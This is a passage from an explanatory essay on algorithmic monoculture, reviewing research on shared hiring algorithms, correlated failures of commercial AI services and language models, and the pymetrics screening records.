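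Sharing a ranking makes no difference in the Plackett–Luce model, which is equivalent to a random utility model with Gumbel noise. This model builds a ranking by drawing one candidate at a time, with better candidates more likely to come up at each draw. Once the top candidate is hired, each remaining candidate is therefore as likely to be next on the same list as to be a fresh evaluator's first choice among those left. A firm does best to use the most accurate ranking available, whatever its rival does.

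The preference for weaker competition can fail too. Kleinberg and Raghavan give an example with candidates worth 3, 2 and 0, in which a more accurate first firm hires the middle candidate more often and the worst one less often, but is no more likely to hire the best. This helps the second firm because it almost never confuses the best candidate with the worst, but ranks the middle candidate above the best about a quarter of the time.

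So the theorem depends on what kind of errors evaluators make, not merely on the presence of errors in their rankings. Nobody can determine the kind of error by mathematics alone, but with a realistic model of the errors and the candidates, researchers can simulate many rankings to check whether the theorem's conditions hold.

### How large the loss is

The theorem shows that some level of accuracy produces a loss, but not how wide the range is or how much the firms lose. In the example, both are small. The paradox occurs only if the algorithm's q is between about 0.450 and 0.468, so that it ranks Rosa first between 59.3% and 60.5% of the time. If it is less accurate, at least one firm has reason to keep its human evaluator. If it is more accurate, two firms that share it hire better people than two firms with human evaluators. A perfect algorithm would always get Rosa and Lee hired, for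 a total of 3. Within the range, the loss is never more than about 0.8%, and at q = 0.46 it is less than 0.5%.

The range is wider if sharing is compared with the best arrangement instead of with two humans. The total is higher when only one firm uses the algorithm than when both do, as long as the algorithm's q is above about 0.40. When q is between 0.40 and 0.45, firms that share the algorithm do better than they did before it existed, but their total would be higher still if only one of them used it.

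Kleinberg and Raghavan give a case with normal noise where the loss is about 4%. They found another case, with three firms and four candidates, where each firm's average hire is worth 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 with humans. Percentages can mislead here because they depend on where zero is. Suppose each hire in the worked example costs 1.24 in wages. The firms' combined profit is then 0.003 with two humans and −0.008 with the algorithm, so sharing turns a profit into a loss, but the difference is still only 0.011. Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) have since proved in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that if values can't be negative, firms that choose freely get at least half of the best possible total under fairly general conditions.

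Hedden and Raghavan call the gap modest, and they doubt that firms without a shared algorithm would make independent decisions. Hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with a non-native accent, so two managers who never speak to each other may still reject the same good applicant. Knight and Leveson found the same problem with separately written programs.

In the worked example, a little correlation between the human evaluators is enough to remove the loss from sharing the algorithm. Suppose the second firm's evaluator sometimes duplicates the first firm's ranking and otherwise ranks the candidates independently. The second hire is worth 1 on average when the ranking is duplicated and 1.054 when it is independent. If duplication happens more than about 21% of the time, two humans do worse than the shared algorithm.

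## A labour market with many firms: who gains and who loses from one algorithm

The loss from sharing an algorithm is small in the two-firm model, but it can be much larger when many firms compete. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) models a labour market with many firms and gives applicants their own preferences, which makes it possible to study how sharing an algorithm affects applicants as well as firms.

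### Stable matching and the shared cutoff

Each applicant has a true value v, and every firm prefers applicants with higher values. Firms see only an estimate, v + X, where X is random noise. Under monoculture, all firms see the same estimate of an applicant, while under polyculture the noise is independent for each firm. The firms have equal numbers of jobs, there are fewer jobs than applicants, and every applicant prefers any job to none. Applicants rank the firms at random, so no firm is more popular than another.

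Peng and Garg assume that the market reaches a stable matching, in which no applicant and firm would both prefer each other to what they have. Each firm then has a cutoff and makes an offer to everyone whose estimate is above it. Applicants take the offer they like best, and at these cutoffs acceptances exactly fill the jobs. Because the firms are alike, they all have the same cutoff, c.

Under monoculture, an applicant gets a job if the one shared estimate is above the cutoff. Under polyculture, it is enough if the highest of the m firms' estimates is:

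Monoculture: P(job) = P(v + X > c)

Polyculture: P(job) = P(v + max(X₁, …, Xₘ) > c′)

The same number of people get jobs whether firms share an algorithm or use different ones (polyculture), because the number of jobs is fixed. Applicants have more chances to clear the cutoff under polyculture, so the cutoff has to be higher. If it stayed the same, fewer people would go without a job, but firms would be hiring more people in total. Sharing an algorithm changes who goes without a job, and whether that is unfair is a separate question.

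Hedden and Raghavan agree that there is no reason to expect much less unemployment under polyculture, with the small caveat that if firms all chase the same candidates, some searches may fail and leave jobs empty. The argument also depends on each person holding only one job. Film festivals, by contrast, can all give their best-actor prizes to the same person, so a shared ranking could leave more actors without a prize.

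### An example with 25 firms

Suppose that true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the noise is equally likely to be anything from −0.5 to 0.5, and there are half as many jobs as applicants. Peng and Garg use these numbers in some of their simulations, and they make the example simple enough to work out by hand.

With a shared estimate, the cutoff is 0.5 and an applicant of value v has probability v of getting a job. The average hire is worth 0.667, compared with 0.5 if firms chose at random and 0.75 if they chose perfectly. The number of firms makes no difference, because they all use the same ranking. With separate estimates, the average value of a hire rises as the number of firms grows.

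| Number of firms with separate estimates | 2 | 5 | 10 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average value of a hire | 0.696 | 0.730 | 0.743 | 0.749 |

Peng and Garg proved that firms approach the perfect result under polyculture as their number grows, if very large errors are rare enough. They never approach it under monoculture unless the shared algorithm is perfect.

This is surprising because the firms don't share any information. It happens because an applicant's highest estimate decides whether they get a job. With 25 draws, the largest error is nearly always close to 0.5, for strong and weak applicants alike. Everyone's highest estimate is therefore roughly v + 0.5, and ranking applicants by it is almost the same as ranking them by v. Peng and Garg compare this to judging students by their best score over many tests. Averaging the scores would be more natural, but the best score also works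 if the amount luck can add is limited.

Separate evaluations can lead to better hires even when each is much less accurate than the shared one. If the range of the noise were three times as wide, a single evaluation shared by all firms would give an average hire worth 0.556, but 25 separate evaluations of that quality would give 0.738. This is still better than sharing the more accurate evaluation.

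### What applicants gain and lose

Under monoculture, an applicant who clears the cutoff at one firm clears it at all of them, so everyone who gets a job gets it at their favourite firm. Under polyculture, many successful applicants have only one or two offers, which may not include their favourite firm. In the example with 25 firms, only 29% of those who get a job under polyculture get their first choice.

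| Applicant's true value | Monoculture: job, always at first choice | Polyculture: any job | Polyculture: job at first choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 62% | 4% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 98% | 14% |
| 0.9 | 90% | almost 100% | 44% |

Applicants somewhat below the middle do better under monoculture, because only noise in the shared estimate can get them hired. For an applicant worth 0.6, the comparison is between a near-certain job, probably not at a favourite firm, and a 60% chance of the ideal job. Which is better depends on how bad it would be to have no job.

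Peng and Garg conclude that applicants do better on average under monoculture, because the same number of them get jobs and they like those jobs more. This advantage depends on applicants wanting different firms, since few can get their first choice under either system if they all want the same one. Peng and Garg therefore simulated markets with 1,000 applicants and ten firms and varied how similar the applicants' preferences were. In every simulation, firms made better hires under polyculture, while successful applicants got jobs at firms they ranked higher on average under monoculture. Hedden and Raghavan add that someone with many offers may be able to bargain for higher pay, though most recent research on this concerns people who already have a job.

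Applying widely helps only under polyculture. In the example, an applicant worth 0.6 who applies to five firms instead of 25 has about a 53% chance of a job instead of 98%, if everyone else still applies everywhere. Under monoculture the chance is 60% either way, and applying only to the favourite firm would be enough. This matters for US college admissions, where applications can cost up to $100 each. Peng and Garg cite figures showing that students who sent 15 or more applications were 2.5 times as likely to have attended a private high school. If some people apply to many more places than others, success under polyculture depends on the number of applications as well as the applicant's quality, and colleges or firms lose some of polyculture's advantage.

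### When separate evaluations make hiring random

The result reverses if the noise has heavy tails, meaning that very large errors are not especially rare. In *Wisdom and Foolishness of Noisy Matching Markets*, Peng and Garg (2024) proved that under polyculture with such noise, every applicant's chance of a job approaches the same probability as the number of firms grows, whatever their true value. Hiring therefore approaches random selection, even though each firm's ranking still contains some information.

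The condition is that for any d > 0,

P(X > x + d | X > x) → 1 as x → ∞

In words, an error that exceeds a very high level will almost certainly exceed it by a further d. This matters because adding firms raises the cutoff. Suppose that Ann is worth one unit more than Ben. If Ann needs an error larger than x to clear the cutoff at some firm, Ben needs one larger than x + 1. The table shows how many times as likely Ann is as Ben to clear it.

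| Noise | x = 2 | x = 5 | x = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 17 | 290 | 40,000 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Pareto, P(X > x) = 1/x² | 2.25 | 1.44 | 1.21 |

With normal noise, a higher cutoff makes Ann's advantage overwhelming. With Pareto noise, which has heavy tails, the advantage fades, because almost anyone who clears a very high cutoff does so through a huge error. In hiring, this might happen if firms occasionally fell for an invented CV. With enough firms, most offers would result from such mistakes. A shared algorithm with the same kind of noise would still be as informative as a single evaluation, so monoculture would give firms better hires.

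Exponential and Gumbel noise both lie between these cases. Kleinberg and Raghavan found that sharing a ranking makes no difference under Gumbel noise, and the same is true here. The highest of m Gumbel draws has the same distribution as one draw plus a constant, so the cutoff rises by that constant and everyone's chance of a job stays the same.

Peng and Garg did not measure the errors of real employers, so it is unclear which case is closest to real hiring. Their results for both light and heavy tails hold for any pattern of applicant preferences and for firms of different sizes, as long as no firm has too large a share of the jobs.

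### How much firms can lose when they choose freely

Kleinberg and colleagues worked out how bad the outcome can be when firms, unlike those in Peng and Garg's model, can choose whether to share a ranking. Their model keeps the rules of the two-firm model, in which firms hire one candidate each in random order, but allows any number of firms. Each firm picks one ranking from a menu that can include both shared and private rankings, and no candidate has a negative value.

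The price of anarchy is the best possible total value of the hires divided by the total in the worst equilibrium, meaning the worst set of choices from which no firm would gain by changing its own. Kleinberg and colleagues' guarantee, that firms get at least half of the best total, means that this ratio is at most 2. (Hedden and Raghavan cite the same result from a 2025 conference.)

The bound requires every ranking on the menu to be "stochastically consistent". This means that for any two candidates and any two places in the ranking, with everyone else's place fixed, the better candidate is at least as likely to have the higher place as the lower. The Mallows model satisfies this condition, and so do estimates with independent normal or Laplace noise. The proof for noisy estimates does not cover Pareto noise.

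The bound follows from what happens in equilibrium to the candidates whom the firms would hire under the best arrangement. Another firm will already have hired some of them by the time their intended firm's turn comes. If those candidates account for at least half of the best total, the equilibrium total is also at least half, because it includes them. Otherwise, the candidates who are still free when their intended firm's turn comes account for more than half of the best total. If a firm switched to the ranking it would use in the best arrangement, it would do at least as well on average as by hiring its intended candidate whenever that candidate was free. Since no firm gains by switching in equilibrium, the firms must already be getting at least half of the best total.

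The bound can't be improved, as an example from Kleinberg and colleagues shows. One candidate is worth 1, another is worth almost as much, and a huge number are worth nothing. Firms can use either of two shared rankings. The first always puts the best candidate at the top but orders everyone else at random, while the second always puts both good candidates near the top. If all firms use the first ranking, they almost certainly hire only one of the good candidates, yet no firm gains by switching to the second. If they all used the second, they would hire both. The best arrangement here is also a monoculture, so the loss comes from firms settling on the worse shared ranking.

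The guarantee gets weaker if rankings are biased. If the correct order of two candidates can be as little as 1 − δ times as likely as the wrong order, the bound becomes 1 + 1/(1 − δ)², or about 2.56 for δ = 0.2. With no restriction on the rankings, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms, although the example that shows this is deliberately unrealistic.

Hedden and Raghavan infer that the option of sharing an algorithm can do only modest harm when firms choose freely. This seems to read too much into the bound. In the example with 25 firms, choosing people at random would achieve two-thirds of the best possible total, so a guarantee of half would allow results worse than random choice. Kleinberg and colleagues also leave open whether a similar bound holds in Peng and Garg's model.

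Hedden and Raghavan have a better argument from incentives. If every competitor relies on one algorithm with limited information, a firm that finds a new source of information can hire good people the others overlooked. A monoculture should therefore last only if its algorithm is so accurate that firms gain little by looking elsewhere.

### One algorithm built from many

Polyculture works well in Peng and Garg's model because the firms' evaluations together contain more information than any single evaluation. A shared algorithm could also use all of that information. Hedden and Raghavan tested this by simulating an ensemble, a single algorithm that averages the estimates every firm would have made separately.

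The simulated market had 1,000 candidates. Their true values were drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.5. In one version, firms took turns hiring one candidate each. In another, each firm had ten jobs and applicants chose among their offers. In both versions, and for every number of firms, the ensemble produced the best hires. Polyculture's hires were slightly worse, and those from an ordinary shared algorithm were worse still.

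The market wastes information by relying on each applicant's highest estimate. The ensemble does better because it averages the estimates, and the average of 25 has only a fifth of the noise of a single one. Averaging also helps with many kinds of heavy-tailed noise. If the noise has a finite mean, the average converges as the number of evaluations grows, even where the highest estimate becomes useless.

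But someone has to build the ensemble, and a vendor might not pay for all the information it would use. If one firm's algorithm uses a personality test and another's looks at candidates' social media, either may add little once the other is available. An ensemble of human opinions would require asking every hiring manager about every candidate, which would largely defeat the purpose of having an algorithm. Hedden and Raghavan reply that competition rewards firms for bringing in new information. But competition also gives firms a reason to keep that information from each other, and an ensemble needs them to share it.

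### Shared results and too little exploration

Sharing can do a different kind of damage when decision-makers learn from the results of their choices. Suppose people repeatedly choose between two options with unknown success rates and see only the result of the option they pick. Computer scientists call this a bandit problem, after the slang term for a slot machine. If each person picks whichever option has the better record so far, and the better option has a run of bad luck early on, people may stop trying it and never discover their mistake.

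Hedden and Raghavan compared a monoculture, in which everyone sees all earlier results, with a polyculture, in which separate groups see only their own results. They checked whether an observer with everyone's data could tell which option was better. In simulations with 1,000 choices, the observer was wrong less often when there were more groups. Hedden and Raghavan also proved that monoculture does worse whenever the process runs long enough.

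The reason is that groups can make up for each other's mistakes. If some groups settle on one option and some on the other, the observer eventually has plenty of data on both. In the long run, the observer can be misled only if every group settles on the worse option. Given the data that everyone starts with, if a single group would do this 20% of the time, three separate groups would all do it 0.8% of the time.

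This helps the observer rather than the people choosing. Each small group is as likely to get stuck in the long run as one large group would be, so the average person is no better off unless someone pools the results and tells them. Platforms such as Google and Netflix also explore on purpose by sometimes showing results they do not expect to be the best. Even without such experiments, varied tastes or a few people who like taking risks can provide enough exploration.

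Hiring also forces some exploration, because firms can't all employ the same person. Hedden and Raghavan ran another simulation with 100 candidates and 200 rounds of hiring, in which every firm saw how all the hires turned out. Polyculture still led to better hires than ordinary monoculture, and it let an observer identify the best candidates more accurately at the end. But an ensemble that pooled all the firms' initial information led to much better hires than either, and the observer could identify the best candidates about as well as under polyculture. So sharing information does not have to reduce exploration much when competition already forces firms to choose differently.

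### Whether language models diverge when it pays

The argument from incentives assumes that firms will behave differently from their competitors when doing so is profitable. But firms may increasingly leave such decisions to AI agents, and there is some evidence that language models are bad at diverging.

*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two firms' agents screen the same applicants, half of whom are highly productive. Each agent can concentrate on CVs or on cover letters, which are equally informative. If the agents choose different documents, 73% of the people hired are highly productive. If they choose the same one, only 69% are. The agents can't communicate, so even if each tosses a fair coin to decide, they will choose the same document half the time, for an average of 71%. Two identical agents that always respond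 in the same way to the same instructions will choose the same document every time.

To test how well models handle this sort of problem, Ballestero and colleagues asked 301 people and 16 language models to name things such as a city, a colour or a month. Some only had to give a valid answer. Others were told they would be rewarded for matching another participant's answer, or for giving a different one. The table shows how often two participants gave the same answer.

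| | No incentive | Reward for matching | Reward for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 36% | 52% | 8% |

The models clearly responded to the incentives, but when the goal was to give different answers, copies of one model still matched far more often than people did. In their written reasoning, the models mostly discussed picking something obscure, which is a sensible approach but doesn't help if the other copy picks the same thing. Telling a model that it was playing against a copy of itself reduced matches by only two percentage points.

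This happened partly because the models didn't use abilities they had. When Ballestero and colleagues asked models to list up to 100 valid answers and then pick one at random, two copies of a model gave the same answer 12% of the time, compared with 26% for the same models in the original test. A firm could therefore get more variety by giving better instructions. Using different models reduced matches further, to 8%. The experiment used models from November 2025, which newer ones have since surpassed, and naming a city is very different from choosing how to screen applicants. The models also had only one try and no chance to learn that they had given the same answer.

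In *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) simulated a freight market to study the effects of feedback. Every day for 30 days, 50 companies with goods to send used language models to choose among 20 trucking firms. Each model ranked three firms, and the load went to the highest-ranked one with room. Firms that had to turn loads away raised their prices.

On the first day, the most popular trucker was the first choice of between 14 and 37 of the 50 companies, depending on the run. The top three together got 79% of first choices on average. Full trucks and rising prices then spread the demand, and by the end of the month the top three's share was about 42%, compared with 18% if companies chose at random. The first-day favourite's share ended up between 15% and 17% however quickly prices adjusted, which suggests that demand spread mostly because trucks were full.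 As demand spread, the average price rose from 0.53 to 0.96, and the companies' gains from trade fell by half.

Mixing models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google made no clear difference, because all three tended to favour the same trucker. With only five runs, though, a modest effect could have gone unnoticed. Giving the models each trucker's remaining capacity for the day cut the top three truckers' share by about a third and doubled the companies' gains, mostly because far fewer loads went undelivered. All the models had nearly identical instructions, so Ezaki and colleagues regard the crowding on the first day as a worst case.

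These market forces pushed companies towards different truckers, but they did not give anyone a new way to judge which truckers were good. In Peng and Garg's model, firms under monoculture already spread out in this way, filling all their jobs with different people. They still make worse hires than under polyculture because they all rely on the same evaluation, and a firm has to look for new information to change that.

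## Shared training data and commercial AI services that fail on the same inputs

In the hiring models, firms that share an algorithm make the same errors by assumption. Bommasani and colleagues' component-sharing hypothesis concerns systems that share only training data or a pretrained model. They tested it in 2022 by training models that shared these components to different degrees. In 2023, Toups and colleagues measured how often commercial AI services failed on the same inputs. Both groups studied systems now several generations old.

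### Training on the same people

Bommasani and colleagues began with three datasets that researchers often use to study fairness: 1,000 German credit records, US Census survey data on 3.6 million people, and records of law students. They trained models for several tasks on each dataset. With the census data, for example, separate models predicted whether a person had a job, how their income compared with the poverty line, and whether they had health insurance. A systemic failure here means that all the models were wrong about the same person, each on a different question.

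The experiment compared two ways of assigning training data to models. In the "fixed" version, the researchers trained every model on data from the same n people. In the "disjoint" version, they trained each model on data from its own n people, drawn at random from the same source. Each model had the same amount of data in both versions, and the error rates were nearly identical. Bommasani and colleagues repeated this with four types of model, from logistic regression to small neural networks, and averaged 25 runs for each training set size.

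Models trained on the same people generally had a higher homogenization ratio. This held across all three datasets and all four types of model, with several exceptions in which the two versions were about equal or the disjoint models were more homogeneous. Bommasani and colleagues show the size of the effect only in graphs. The gap closed as the training sets grew, which makes sense because two large random samples of the same population contain much the same information.

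The experiment is a narrow test of data sharing, because even the models trained on disjoint data used the same census or the same bank. Two real companies might collect data in different countries or from different kinds of customer, so the experiment may understate how much companies would gain from using separate data sources.

Bommasani and colleagues also used the census data to measure homogenization by race. The group ratios stayed close to 1 while the individual ratios were clearly higher, so an audit by race would have missed most of the joint failures.

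### Building on the same pretrained model

Bommasani and colleagues expected shared pretrained models to have a similar effect, and they expected it to be stronger when adaptation changed less of the pretrained model. Linear probing leaves the pretrained model unchanged and trains only a final layer on top of it. BitFit adjusts only the model's bias terms, which are 0.08% of the parameters, and full fine-tuning adjusts every parameter. The researchers therefore expected the most homogenization from probing, then BitFit, then fine-tuning, and the least from models that share no pretrained model.

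For images, they used CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on a huge collection of captioned pictures. They adapted it to detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities, and trained models of the same design from scratch on those photographs alone. Probing produced more homogeneous outcomes than fine-tuning, as predicted. But the models trained from scratch produced the most homogeneous outcomes, contrary to the hypothesis.

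They suggest that the models trained from scratch all picked up the quirks of the celebrity photographs because they were trained only on that dataset, while CLIP's much broader training data made this less of a problem for the others. This is plausible, but the comparison changed both whether the models shared a pretrained model and how much data they had learned from. A cleaner test would have compared models that all used CLIP with models that each used a different pretrained model.

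For text, Bommasani and colleagues adapted the language model RoBERTa to four tasks, such as judging film reviews and detecting hate speech. Probing again homogenized outcomes the most, while BitFit and full fine-tuning were about equal. BitFit leaves more than 99.9% of the parameters unchanged, so the number of shared parameters can't explain how much each method homogenizes outcomes. The evidence from text is weaker than the evidence from images because each task used different texts. The researchers couldn't follow individuals from one model to the next and could only compare texts by gender.

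So the way developers adapted a shared model clearly mattered, but the experiments did not establish that sharing a model makes outcomes more homogeneous than using separate models. Later language models provide better evidence of that effect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports more correlated errors among models with the same developer or base architecture.

### Nine commercial services

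Toups and colleagues moved from laboratory models to commercial products, using an existing audit called HAPI. Its creators had sent the same inputs to commercial AI services every year from 2020 to 2022. The audit covers three tasks: recognizing spoken commands, naming the emotion on a face, and deciding whether a review is positive or negative. Each task has three competing services, from companies including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Baidu. The audit has eleven datasets and, according to Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023), 1.7 million data points.

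For each dataset, Toups and colleagues filled in a failure matrix and compared the independence baseline with how often all three services failed on the same input. The table gives four of the eleven results.

| Dataset | Error rates of the three services | All three fail | Expected if independent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces (RAFDB) | 28%, 34%, 39% | 15.2% | 3.8% | 4 |
| Spoken digits (DIGIT) | 22%, 26%, 47% | 12.9% | 2.7% | 5 |
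| Chinese takeaway reviews (WAIMAI) | 11%, 15%, 18% | 6.5% | 0.3% | 22 |
| Spoken commands (FLUENT) | 1.9%, 2.5%, 8.1% | 1.0% | 0.004% | 260 |

On all eleven datasets, the services all failed together and all succeeded together more often than the baseline predicts. The ratios range from about 3 to 260, but this mostly reflects how accurate the services were. A more informative figure is the share of the most accurate service's failures on which the other two also failed. This was very roughly half on most of the datasets. On the takeaway reviews it was 59%, compared with the less than 3% expected if the services' errors had been independent. A customer who switched vendors after a mistake would therefore often have found that the new service failed on the same input.

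Much newer systems also fail on the same inputs. *ClinEdge* (2026) tested seven leading AI systems that can read medical images on 32 difficult cases from real patients. All seven failed on 11 of the cases, and only one case was solved by all of them. On one hip X-ray, every system missed a hidden second fracture. On average, two systems both passed or both failed a case 74% of the time, compared with 67% if their failures had been independent. With only 32 cases, these figures are rough, and a benchmark of unusual cases will contain many that are hard for everyone.

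### Improvements that left the shared failures in place

Toups and colleagues used HAPI's three years of data to check who benefited every time a service's accuracy rose by at least half a percentage point from one year to the next. On average, both competitors also failed on 27% of the inputs that the service had been getting wrong, but on only about 10% of the inputs that it newly got right.

The error rate of Amazon's review service on the takeaway reviews fell by 2.5 percentage points between 2020 and 2021, which means it got a net 303 more reviews right. But the number of systemic failures, where Amazon, Baidu and Google all got the same review wrong, did not fall. Amazon corrected 78 of these errors and made 78 new ones on reviews that the other two were already getting wrong.

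A review that both competitors read correctly is probably easy, so Amazon's error on it may have been a fluke that almost any new version would have corrected. Errors that all three services make are likely to be harder to fix, so the result does not establish that vendors were neglecting the people whom every service failed. Even so, it shows that a vendor can report real progress while those people, who have no working alternative, see very little of it.

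### Dermatologists and models

Toups and colleagues also studied a higher-stakes case, using an existing dataset of 656 photographs of skin lesions with biopsy results showing which lesions were malignant. They compared two AI models, ModelDerm and DeepDerm, with two board-certified dermatologists who had judged the same photographs.

Both pairs had more homogeneous outcomes than independence would predict, but the dermatologists' outcomes were more homogeneous than the models'. This supports the doubt that Hedden and Raghavan raised about hiring managers, since it shows that replacing two people with two algorithms does not necessarily replace independent judgments with correlated ones.

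The models did worse on differences between skin tones. The rate at which both models failed was 8.2 percentage points above the baseline for the darkest skin tones and 1.5 points below it for the lightest. The dermatologists' results showed no significant difference by skin tone, though they were more homogeneous than the models' for every group. Earlier research had already found that both doctors and models were less accurate on dark skin. The new finding is that a second AI opinion protected dark-skinned patients less than the models' error rates would suggest. But the comparison included only two models and two doctors, so the contrast may depend heavily on which ones were chosen.

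### Sharing or difficulty

The services' failures could be correlated because they were built from the same parts or because some inputs are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee showed that differences in difficulty can produce correlated failures even in separately written programs. Toups and colleagues could not test whether shared parts were responsible because the vendors had not disclosed how they built their services. Connor Toups told Stanford HAI that the team knew nothing about the training data or models.

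Disagreement among human labellers can indicate that an image is difficult. Ten people had labelled each photograph in one of the face datasets, and the services failed together more often on photographs the labellers disagreed about. But joint failures exceeded the baseline even on photographs where all ten people agreed. In the skin study, the models' joint failures were close to the baseline on the 356 images that both dermatologists got right, and well above it on the 155 that both got wrong. The models also both succeeded more often than expected on those 155 images, which is hard to explain by difficulty alone.

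Toups and colleagues also tested how uneven the difficulty of inputs would have to be to fit the data. They assumed that inputs have two levels of difficulty, that the harder ones are hard for every service, and that failures are otherwise independent. Under these assumptions, about a quarter of inputs had to be about 3.5 times as hard as average.

The takeaway reviews show how extreme this can get. Suppose that the services make all their errors on the same fifth of the reviews. Their error rates on that fifth are then five times their overall rates, or 55%, 75.5% and 90.5%, and all three fail on

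0.2 × 0.55 × 0.755 × 0.905 = 7.5%

of all reviews. The observed figure was 6.5%, so the real errors must have been nearly this concentrated if difficulty of this kind was the only cause.

Even a perfect fit would not show why those reviews are hard. The reviewers may have written ambiguously, or all three vendors may have trained on data with few reviews of that sort. Toups and colleagues use independence as their baseline because an input's difficulty depends on the system classifying it, so a baseline that adjusted for difficulty could also hide the shared weaknesses they wanted to measure.

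*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) shows that this can happen in practice. The researchers trained 57 models to predict whether people in US Census data earned more than $50,000. Forty were random forests, which combine many decision trees and tend to make similar errors. When they analysed the forests alone and used the forests' mistakes to estimate how hard each person was to predict, almost no excess correlation remained. When they added the other kinds of model to the analysis, the correlation among the forests reappeared, because some people who were hard for the forests to predict were easy for the other models.

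They also proved that a flexible enough notion of difficulty can explain any pattern of joint failure. Three systems can succeed or fail on an input in eight possible combinations. An analyst could sort inputs into eight types, one for each combination, and claim that an input's type determined its result. This would leave no correlation to explain, but only because the analyst had relabelled the data. Ignoring difficulty, however, can exaggerate the problem. When Jo and colleagues accounted for question difficulty in an analysis of 72 language models, most of the apparent excess correlation disappeared.

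The fixed and disjoint experiment avoids part of this problem. People were equally hard to predict in both versions, so any systematic difference between the versions must come from sharing the training data. But many of the joint failures also occurred without shared data, and difficulty could explain those. Neither study can show how much of the joint failure in commercial services comes from shared parts. The cause makes no immediate difference to a person whom every service fails, but it matters for the remedy, because building services from different parts will not help much if a recording is too noisy for any of them.

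### Training models to fail on different people

If sharing data is part of the cause, a vendor that supplies several firms could try to train models that fail on different people. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) works out how far the vendor can do this with only one dataset. The goal is to find k models that are each accurate and are rarely all wrong about the same person.

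Let q be the chance that a model trained on a random sample is wrong about a particular person. If k models are each trained on a separate sample, the chance that all of them are wrong about that person is qᵏ, while for k copies of one model it is still q. The goal is to get close to qᵏ without collecting k times as much data.

Whether that can work depends on what caused the errors. Most training methods involve random choices, such as the order in which a model sees its examples. Retraining on the same data will often correct an error caused by an unlucky choice, but it won't correct one caused by the data.

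Suppose that one in 1,000 past applicants belongs to a small group whose members are qualified for an unusual reason. If the vendor has records of 1,000 applicants, there is a 37% chance that none of them belongs to this group. In that case, all the models may reject the group's members, however many models the vendor trains. With 3,000 records the chance falls to 5%, and with 7,000 to about 0.1%. Cohen and colleagues proved that for some problems, reducing the chance of joint failure to γ requires an amount of data that grows in proportion to log(1/γ).

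Their positive result uses a property called replicability. Roughly, a training method is replicable if it gives the same prediction about a person when it runs on a new sample with the same random choices. Let ρ be a bound on how often the two predictions differ. If q is below one-half, then for a share of at least 1 − √ρ of possible datasets, k models trained on the same data with fresh random choices satisfy

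P(all k are wrong) ≤ (2q + √ρ)ᵏ

With q = 5% and ρ = 1%, the bound for three models is 0.2³, or 0.8%, and it holds for at least 90% of datasets. This form of consistency produces variety because, if changing the data hardly ever changes the prediction, the errors must come mainly from the random choices, which are made afresh for each new model.

However, the amount of data needed for replicability grows roughly with 1/ρ², which is 10,000 when ρ is 1%. Training three models on separate samples takes only three times as much data as training one. Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend separate samples unless the vendor needs replicability for some other reason.

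A vendor that can't get more data has to divide what it has between the models, which makes each one less accurate. Cohen and colleagues ran no experiments to measure the loss. In the simplest theoretical case, where the training method can find a perfect rule, the error rate it can guarantee is roughly inversely proportional to the amount of data, so halving the data about doubles the guaranteed error. In return, two models trained on separate halves have a better worst-case guarantee against joint failure than two copies of a model trained on everything, though the improvement is only logarithmic in the amount of data. Fewer applicants would be wrongly rejected by both firms, but each firm would make more mistakes, and the vendor's clients might not want to pay for that.

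The benefit is less certain where no perfect rule exists. Separate samples make the models' errors independent for any one person, but some people remain harder to judge than others, so Eckhardt and Lee's result applies again. Two such models, each with a 4% error rate, could both fail on between 0.16% and 4% of people.

Separate samples also do not prevent shared failures caused by a common pretrained model. Suppose that half of the pretrained models a vendor might use would give a certain person a 40% chance of a wrong decision, and the other half would give no chance of one. Three models built on separately trained bases would all fail this person 0.8% of the time (0.2³), because each has an average failure rate of 20%. If all three use the same base, they would all fail 3.2% of the time (half of 0.4³). Adapting the same base again generally will not remove its existing blind spots. The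 vendor would need a different base, but pretrained models are so expensive to make that developers can usually justify the cost only by using them many times.

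## Three million job applicants screened by one vendor

Toups and colleagues could not find out whether the services they tested shared any parts, but the models Bommasani and colleagues studied for *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* clearly did. Bommasani's team obtained records from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants for large employers. The records cover 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. Under the data agreement, pymetrics could have confidential information removed from the paper but could not veto its findings.

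### How pymetrics screens applicants

Applicants play 12 or 16 short online games meant to measure traits such as processing speed, trust and planning. One game is meant to gauge people's appetite for risk from the way they pop balloons. Applicants can play only once every 330 days. If they apply for another job through pymetrics in that time, pymetrics reuses their results.

To build a model for a role, pymetrics collects game results from at least 50 of the employer's current staff in that role. It then trains the model to tell these employees apart from random people in its database. The model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1. Applicants who score above 0.5 get a "recommend", and those who score below it get a "do not recommend".

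The models are therefore based on different employers' staff, but they come from the same vendor, rely largely on the same games and learn from comparisons with the same database. Each applicant's game results are also reused, so someone who plays badly because of a headache carries that result into every application the vendor screens for most of a year.

On average, the models did not recommend 41.8% of applications. Bommasani and colleagues count these as rejections because the average position attracted 2,404 applications, too many for recruiters to read. This assumption is probably right for most positions, but the researchers don't know whom the employers interviewed or hired, and clients used the scores in different ways. The researchers cite work on smaller applicant pools in which recruiters still shortlisted between 18% and 31% of the people ranked in the bottom half.

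### Applicants whom no model recommended

Some employers in the records used the same model, which is monoculture in the strict sense. Of the 555 models, 42 served more than one employer, and 142 pairs of employers shared at least one model. Someone who applied to both employers in such a pair could get exactly the same score twice. Very few people applied to both, though, so Bommasani and colleagues focused on everyone who applied to several positions, whichever models those positions used.

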